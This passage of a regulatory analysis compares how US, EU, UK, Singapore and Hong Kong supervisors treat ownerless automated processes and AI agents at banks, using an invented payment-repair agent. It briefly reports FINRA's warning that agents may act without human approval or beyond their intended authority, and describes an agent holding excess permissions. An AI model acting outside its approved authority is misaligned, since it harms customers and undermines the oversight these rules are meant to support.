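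The framework treats the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the "attack surface", the points through which an intruder could do harm. It also suggests recording who or what may start an agent. The refund agent, which a stranger could start, would fail on that point. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* says the framework also points to least-privilege permissions, rate limits, kill switches and tested fallback processes.

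The OCC suggests that a bank may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An examiner could object if the payment-repair agent started correcting customers' addresses, even if every correction was accurate. An orphaned agent is especially exposed to this because nobody remains to say what its approved purpose was.

Retirement gets less attention. Morrison Foerster lists it as the last stage at which a bank may consider compliance, after design, development, procurement, deployment, monitoring and change management. The framework also mentions approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates", which could include a decision to shut an agent down. Neither passage sets out a full retirement sequence covering queued work, credentials and tests.

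A bank still faces these questions when it buys its agent from a supplier, because outsourcing generally leaves the bank accountable. National Law Review notes that this accountability extends to AI the supplier bought from another company with which the bank has no contract. If the departed owner of an orphaned agent bought it on a company card, the bank may need to find the supplier before it can find out what model is making the decisions.

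The language throughout is permissive. A bank "may" document a purpose and "could" consider a control, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Mayer Brown reads this as a way to apply existing expectations to AI. Under this approach and the August rule, an examiner can ask who owns an agent and record an observation if nobody does, but needs evidence of harm or a violation to issue an MRA. Still, a bank that cannot answer such questions will probably find it harder to persuade an examiner that a later loss was an isolated accident.

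State supervisors are taking a similar approach. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents them, issued its own framework for examining AI in September.

### New York's access rules and FINRA's remarks on agents

New York has binding rules that come closer to the problem. The state's Department of Financial Services regulates cybersecurity at the firms it licenses through Part 500, which it strengthened in 2023. A firm must limit users' access to what their jobs require, review all access privileges at least once a year, remove or disable accounts and access that nobody needs, and promptly end access when people leave. It must also keep an inventory of its information systems that lists each system's owner where applicable. Every year, the firm's top executive and its head of information security must certify that the firm materially complied or acknowledge that it did not.

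Part 500 covers state-chartered banks, insurers and many other firms with a New York licence. It does not cover national banks themselves, so the largest US banks may come under it only through licensed affiliates.

When the analyst who built the payment-repair agent left, the bank disabled their login the same afternoon, which would have met Part 500's duty to end a leaver's access. The agent's service account is harder to classify. Part 500 defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent or other person, and "agent" there means someone acting for the firm, not software. But a privileged account is one that can perform security functions ordinary users cannot, and the definition expressly includes service accounts. The agent had four permissions to create keys and grant access, so its account would probably have qualified as privileged, and the bank would have had to limit what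 the account could do and review it.

If the agent had done the same daily work without security permissions, the user review, read narrowly, might not have covered it. The inventory duty would still apply to the system it ran on, but a single entry for a payments server could cover dozens of scripts. Timing is also a weakness, because an agent that made 200 decisions a day and lost its owner the day after an annual review could make about 73,000 decisions before the next one.

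For brokers, the most direct statement on AI agents is in the 2026 annual oversight report from FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, which the SEC oversees. FINRA discusses agents as a developing risk and warns that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, that their many steps can be hard to trace, and that they may misuse sensitive data. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access, where to require human involvement, and how to record and restrict what agents do.

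The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's supervision rule already requires each firm to designate a registered principal, a qualified supervisor, for each type of business it conducts. A broker's orphaned agent may therefore fall under a principal who has never heard of it. FINRA could enforce that rule against the firm without any rule on AI, much as the SEC used its market access rule against Knight.

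### Citibank and the cost of slow repairs

In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank, a systemically important national bank owned by Citigroup, $400 million and ordered it to overhaul its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC described the failings as long-standing and treated them as unsafe or unsound practices. The order also required the bank to get the agency's agreement before making significant acquisitions. The Federal Reserve issued a related order against Citigroup.

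In July 2024 the OCC fined Citibank another $75 million because the bank had not met milestones for the repairs or made enough lasting progress. The OCC also amended its 2020 order to require the bank to check every quarter whether it was devoting enough resources to the work. The Federal Reserve fined Citigroup about $61 million at the same time. The OCC ended the amendment in December 2025 but left the 2020 order in place.

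The OCC's actions against Citibank are relevant because an examiner would probably treat a bank's missing owners and incomplete inventories as problems of data governance and internal controls. They also show that a weakness can bring a large fine without a single dramatic failure. The OCC did not present the actions as a case about orphaned processes, and they are not evidence that Citibank had any.

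Today the OCC would need to show that such weaknesses had materially harmed the bank's financial condition or were likely to. It would need to show less harm at a bank as large and complex as Citibank than at most others, so the rule might not have prevented the 2020 order. The 2024 fine was for the bank's failure to carry out that order, which is a separate ground for a penalty.

The 2024 fine may be the more useful precedent for a bank with orphans. If the invented bank promised its examiners that all 52 orphans would have owners by June and had dealt with only 20 by the following March, the examiners could prove its slow progress more easily than the original danger. A bank should therefore set dates it can meet and not announce a complete clean-up that depends on people who are still hard to find.

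### Do agents need rules of their own?

One view is that existing controls are enough to manage AI agents. The OCC's instruction not to treat AI as a separate category of risk depends on this view. A wrong payment harms the customer equally whether a clerk, a script or an agent sent it, and named owners, narrow permissions, change control and tested shutdowns all predate AI agents. The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance as making room for responsible innovation. Rules that name a technology can also become outdated quickly, and guidance written for statistical models in 2011 fit language models poorly.

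An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, makes the opposing case. It accepts that the 2011 guidance did not suit language models and that the OCC was right to remove it, but argues that the risk comes from removing it without a replacement. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had found that the 2011 guidance legally counted as a rule despite its label. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking questions regardless of what the new text leaves out. The November framework partly answers this criticism by providing the questions, but it does not set requirements.

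ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that in 2024 Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, argued that the consequences of weak controls "increase steeply" as AI moves from supplying information to assisting staff and then to acting for them. Hsu wanted banks to establish proper controls and clear accountability before each new phase. This is stricter than the present framework, under which a bank may consider such steps.

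Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, according to the framework, validating a system once may not be enough when a vendor's update or a changed instruction can alter how it behaves. A requirement to retest agents after a vendor's update would address this problem, which traditional rules were not designed to handle.

A rule on ownership is different, because only 15 of the invented division's 52 orphans are AI agents. An AI-only rule would not cover the other 37, and it would give banks a reason to describe a doubtful process as ordinary software. A simpler rule would require a named owner for every process that can move money, change customer records or send out confidential data, and the process would lose its access within a fixed period if the owner left and nobody took over. This rule would need no definition of AI,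 but it would cost more to apply, and the OCC's case-by-case approach may be more sensible for a small bank with a few dozen simple scripts.

The argument for a binding duty is stronger at the largest banks, which have the most processes and the most frequent changes of staff, and whose failures can spread to other firms. Under the August rule, a missing owner may be easy to correct today, but examiners may be unable to link it to material harm until a loss occurs. An explicit legal duty to name an owner would let an examiner issue an MRA for the violation without first estimating how much money the process might lose.

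## What supervisors in Europe, the United Kingdom and Asia treat as a weakness

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has criticised unclear ownership of AI more openly than the US agencies have. Pedro Machado (2026), who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, set out its position in a February speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*. Machado said that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI, and that supervisors keep finding "fragmented ownership", in which IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions each hold part of the responsibility and nobody is clearly accountable for the whole.

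Fragmented ownership can hide an orphaned process or agent, as it did with the payment-repair agent. The speech is evidence that this problem recurs, but Machado did not say how many banks have it.

Banks that use AI for credit risk and fraud detection told the ECB in workshops that their decades of experience with models had equipped them well. Machado agreed that this experience helps but said that banks cannot handle AI just by extending their existing frameworks. They need clearer accountability for AI-driven decisions, stronger senior oversight, and more challenge from risk management, compliance and internal audit. Machado called the ECB's approach technology-neutral, so the same criticism could apply to an overnight script that has no owner.

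### What the ECB can do about a finding

The speech did not mention penalties. The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, which include banks' governance of AI, rely mostly on ordinary supervision, in which inspectors visit a bank and its joint supervisory team follows up on what they find.

Under the 2013 regulation that made it a bank supervisor, the ECB can act when a bank's arrangements and processes do not ensure sound management of its risks. It can order the bank to improve them, hold more capital or limit some of its business, and it can remove unsuitable directors. A governance weakness can therefore justify a measure before it has caused the bank any loss. Under the US rule of August 2026, an examiner can issue a formal finding on the same weakness only if it involves a violation of law or a reasonable prospect of material financial harm.

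A bank that ignores a binding ECB decision can face a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a bank with a yearly turnover of €3.65 billion, the maximum is €500,000 a day, or about €90 million over six months. As with Citibank's second fine, the supervisor would need to prove only that the repair was late. The ECB rarely imposes these penalties, and most findings end with the bank agreeing to a list of repairs and dates.

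### DORA's rules on systems, accounts and access

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets binding rules on information and communication technology (ICT) for 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and trading venues. A firm's management body is ultimately responsible for ICT risk. It is therefore legally responsible for any orphaned process, even though the directors of a large bank will not know what an individual analyst's script does.

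DORA defines an ICT asset as any software or hardware asset in the systems a firm uses. The definition has no exception for AI agents, unlike the US model guidance, or for software that follows fixed rules. If the invented bank were in the EU, all 52 of its orphans would probably count as ICT assets.

Article 8 of DORA requires firms to document the business functions that ICT supports, the roles and responsibilities involved, and the assets behind them, and to check at least once a year that this documentation is adequate (Advisera, *Full Text of DORA Regulation*). Firms must also update their inventories periodically and after every major change (ISO Docs, *Article 8, Identification, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*). One employee's resignation is probably not a major change in this sense, so an inventory could list a departed employee as an owner until the next periodic update.

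The detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), which is also binding. Several of them bear on the payment-repair agent:

| Article | What the firm must provide for | How it applies to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A record of each asset's identifier, location, owner, supported business functions and exposure to outside networks | The agent needed an entry with an owner's name |
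| 7 | Management of cryptographic keys from creation to revocation and destruction | The key on the server, and any copy the analyst made, had to have an end |
| 8 | Procedures for scheduling, handling errors, recovery and deinstallation | Somebody had to know how to stop and remove it |
| 16 | Testing and approval of systems before use, including, according to risk, those that users build outside the IT department | The analyst could not simply put it into service |
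| 20 | Management of every account from creation to termination | The service account counts, because the article covers systems as well as people |
| 21 | Least privilege, and no combinations of rights that could get around controls | The agent held 34 permissions it did not need for its daily work |

Article 21 also requires firms to withdraw access rights without undue delay when someone's employment ends or the access is no longer necessary. Firms must update access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would materially damage the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Payments would probably qualify. As under New York's Part 500, disabling the analyst's login would have met the duty on leavers. The duty to withdraw unnecessary access is more useful here because it also applies when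 nobody has left.

Six months between reviews is shorter than New York's year, but reviewers may still miss that an owner has left, because they are checking the access and not the person behind it.

The regulation also does not define "owner", so a firm could enter the technical custodian instead of the accountable owner. An EU bank that wants the field to be useful has to define the term itself.

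DORA's rule on legacy systems can miss orphaned processes. All but the smallest firms must assess the risk of all their legacy systems at least once a year. *DORA033*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, quotes the rule in full. A legacy system is one at the end of its life that the firm still uses but cannot upgrade, or that its supplier no longer supports. This definition depends on the supplier and the technology, so it excludes an orphaned agent on a current platform. Knight's Power Peg would probably not have counted either, because it sat inside a modern router and Knight no longer used it. The general duties to record and test software would have been more likely to catch it.

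### Algorithmic trading in the EU and the UK

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers investment firms that use algorithms to trade, is much more specific about people. Compliance staff must at all times be able to contact those responsible for each trading system or algorithm. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. Firms must record what each material change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. That record would help a successor, though it need not include the reason for the change.

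Before an algorithm goes live, the firm tests whether it behaves as intended and still works in stressed markets. Every year the firm reviews its algorithms, governance and continuity plans. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit examines it if the firm has an audit function, and senior management approves it. The annual review is a good opportunity to find an algorithm whose responsible person has left, provided the algorithm is on the firm's list.

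The regulation also requires a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue. For this to work, the firm has to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event, a period in which Knight lost about $850,000 on average.

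Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, and it does not by itself stop a faulty program from sending new orders. A firm therefore also needs the price, size and volume limits that the regulation requires it to apply before sending each order.

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, had already set out further expectations in a June 2018 supervisory statement, *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18). The PRA expects firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their trading algorithms and their owners, and to document their risk controls and kill switches, including who may use them. A named senior manager is responsible for algorithmic trading as a whole.

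Both documents cover only trading, so they don't apply to the payment-repair agent, which sends money to customers' suppliers all day but places no orders on a market. A firm breaches a specific rule when a trading algorithm loses its owner, but only DORA or general governance standards apply when an equally powerful payments process does.

### Model risk and the accountability of British managers

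The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these firms to keep a comprehensive inventory of models, classify each one by risk, and give model owners, developers and users distinct responsibilities. It also expects independent validators to review the models and firms to restrict the use of any that perform badly.

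The PRA defines a model more broadly than US agencies did in April 2026. Its definition covers systems and approaches whose output is a number, a judgement or a category, and the PRA intended its principles to apply to AI. The payment-repair agent, which uses payment data to choose between three actions, could well be a model in the UK, though not under the US guidance. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, but a simple copying script would still not be covered.

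A British supervisor can also ask which executive is responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities that the regulators hold. When the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulators can act against the manager personally if they show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. SS1/23 expects a bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework.

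The PRA has used these powers after a technology failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the bank properly managed the supplier running the project. The case did not involve an orphaned process, but it concerned a manager's oversight of a system he had not built and did not operate. An executive whose department contains 331 automated processes is in the same position.

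The regime's handover rule would also suit automated processes. It requires a firm to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need to do the job, and firms commonly do this through a written handover from the predecessor. No equivalent rule applies when an analyst leaves a script behind. The senior manager remains accountable for the script's department, but the regime does not ensure that anyone can explain the script. That accountability gives the senior manager a strong reason to have the inventory checked.

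The UK authorities have mostly relied on these existing rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised them for waiting to see how the technology developed. It urged the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how senior managers' accountability applies when AI causes harm. That month the FCA opened a review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills. The review covered agents that act for consumers, which raise other questions, such as whether a customer authorised a purchase. It was not primarily about agents that banks run internally.

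### Spreadsheets in systemically important banks

Many of the invented division's processes were spreadsheets and macros, which the AI frameworks mostly don't cover. The best-known supervisory text that mentions them is *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, published it in January 2013. The committee had concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that many large banks could not add up their exposures quickly or accurately. Globally systemically important banks had until January 2016 to comply.

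Under the principle on accuracy, a bank that relies on manual processes and desktop applications like spreadsheets and databases needs effective safeguards, such as an end-user computing policy, and must apply them consistently. Under the principle on data architecture, the bank assigns ownership of risk data to business and IT staff, who share responsibility for its quality throughout its life.

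If figures from the orphaned cash-forecast spreadsheet reach the bank's liquidity reports, a supervisor could treat the missing owner as a data governance failure. BCBS 239 would not apply to the branch opening-hours script, which has nothing to do with risk reporting.

When the Basel Committee reviewed progress in November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline, only two of the 31 large banks it assessed complied fully with all the principles. The principles cover much more than spreadsheets, but the result shows how slowly even well-funded banks have established where their figures come from.

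The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, published in May 2024, sets out what it expects of the banks it directly supervises. It makes the management body responsible and expects banks to appoint data owners with defined duties and to document the path each important figure takes from its source to the report. Data-quality controls have to cover the steps on that path that staff do by hand or in end-user tools. A bank that traced its figures this way would find many of the spreadsheets that its managers forgot to declare and its system searches missed.

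The Basel principles are not law, and the ECB's guide creates no new legal requirements. Supervisors use both to judge whether a bank meets the binding rules on risk management, and the ECB can then use the powers described above. Supervisors will tend to focus on the figures in the reports. But a macro that sends refunds and feeds no risk report may also have no owner, and it could do more direct harm.

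### Singapore's AI guidelines

Singapore now has the most explicit supervisory expectations about who answers for each use of AI. Its financial regulator, MAS, proposed them in November 2025 in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents as well as older kinds of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

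The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that financial institutions should meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and the remaining sections by 7 October 2028. The first phase includes the inventory. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that the inventory should record the approved uses of each system or model, the training data and the people accountable. Testing, monitoring and human control come in the second phase.

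The 2025 draft was more detailed. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* describes an inventory that would also show each system's life-cycle status, its dependencies and whether anyone had validated it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* lists controls for retiring AI that a firm no longer needs or that exceeds its risk tolerance. A system does not meet either condition just by losing its owner. Under the draft's wording, a useful agent with a low error rate could stay in service indefinitely without an owner, although its inventory entry would be wrong.

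The draft also excluded tools whose output depends only on rules programmed in advance, so it would not have covered most of the invented division's 37 orphans that are not AI agents. Singapore's binding notice on cyber hygiene does apply to ordinary software. It requires firms to secure every administrative account, which would matter for any process that can create keys or grant permissions.

The industry's main objections concerned the inventory. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, told MAS that an inventory with full details of every use of AI could impose an immense operational burden and discourage adoption. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and minimal details for the rest. It also noted that the draft was unclear on whether several agents running on one underlying system each needed an entry, and warned that the inventory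 could become unmanageable.

Both objections have some force. An agent platform may create hundreds of short-lived agents a day, and nobody would read a list of them. But if ten analysts each build an agent on the same platform and the bank records only the platform, the entry would name the platform's manager and would still look current after all ten analysts had resigned. One entry for each purpose and set of permissions would avoid both problems. A minimal entry for low-risk uses is also reasonable if it includes the owner and the account, because the bank needs both to compare the inventory with its personnel records.

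MAS accepted some of the industry's points. ASIFMA had opposed a compulsory AI committee, and the final guidelines allow firms to use existing governance structures instead. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, for example when staff use AI to proofread e-mails. ASIFMA had also wanted MAS to limit the guidelines to AI that a firm buys directly, but The Straits Times reports that firms remain accountable for AI that a third party developed or operates.

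The guidelines do not have the force of law, but Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, written before the final version, described MAS as increasingly likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections. According to Fintech News Singapore, MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on further guidance about agents and has not committed to making its SAFR framework mandatory. A clear expectation about what should happen to an agent when its owner leaves would fit well in that consultation.

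### Hong Kong on blaming the machine

If the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking supervisor, finds problems with a bank's internal controls, it will never accept the explanation that the machine caused them, Raymond Chan said at the Asian Financial Forum 2026 (The Standard, 2026). Chan, who heads the authority's enforcement and anti-money-laundering work, noted that AI now sometimes makes decisions instead of only assisting, but he also encouraged banks to adopt it quickly.

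Chan's conference remark carries some weight because it came from the official in charge of enforcement, but it is not a rule, and the forum discussion was mainly about fraud. By Chan's reasoning, the bank in the payment-repair case could not defend 180 misdirected payments by saying that the agent chose the accounts, and could not easily defend them by saying that the analyst had left. That reasoning holds the bank responsible but does not settle who inside it should have been watching. Britain's senior managers regime and Singapore's inventory both try to answer that question.

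### How the regimes compare

An international bank may have to satisfy several of these regimes with one inventory. It could adopt DORA's scope, which covers ordinary software as well as AI, and DORA's six-monthly access reviews for important systems. The EU trading rules are the best model for stopping a process quickly, and the British regime is the best model for holding an executive accountable for the result. The regimes are weakest on retiring processes, since none requires a process to stop, or even prompts a special review, when the person accountable for it leaves.

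In the table, "not specified" means that the regime has no particular requirement on the point. Broader duties may still apply.

| Regime | Inventory | Owner | Access review | Stopping | Retirement | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA and its delegated regulation | All ICT assets | Recorded for each asset, but not defined | Yearly; every six months for critical or important functions | Procedures for errors, rollback and recovery | Deinstallation procedures; revocation of keys | Yes |
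| EU: algorithmic trading | Yearly review of algorithms; records of changes | People responsible for each algorithm | Firm identifies and limits people with critical access | Kill function for unexecuted orders | Not specified | Yes |
| UK: algorithmic trading (SS5/18) | Trading algorithms | Owners, plus a senior manager | Not specified | Documented kill switches | Not specified | No; supervisory expectation |
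| UK: model risk (SS1/23) | Models, including AI | Model owners, plus a senior manager | Not specified | Restrictions on using a model | No set procedure | No; supervisory expectation |
| UK: senior managers regime | Senior managers' responsibilities, not processes | An executive for each area | Not specified | Not specified | Handover between senior managers only | Yes |
| Basel principles and ECB guide on risk data | Sources and paths of risk data | Data owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No; supervisors use them to judge compliance |
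| Singapore: AI guidelines | Uses of AI, from October 2027 | People accountable for each use | Draft: controlled access, no interval | Draft: contingency plans for high-risk AI | Draft: controls for decommissioning | No; supervisory expectation |
| Hong Kong: Chan's statement | Not specified | The bank cannot blame the machine | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No; signals how enforcement staff will respond |
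| US: April model guidance and OCC framework | Models in use or development; optional for other AI | People named for models; optional for other AI | Least privilege suggested, no interval | Kill switches and fallbacks suggested | Mentioned as a stage | No; formal findings need a violation or material harm |
| New York: Part 500 | Information systems | System owner, where applicable | Yearly | Not specified | Removal of unneeded accounts and access | Yes, for firms the state licenses |
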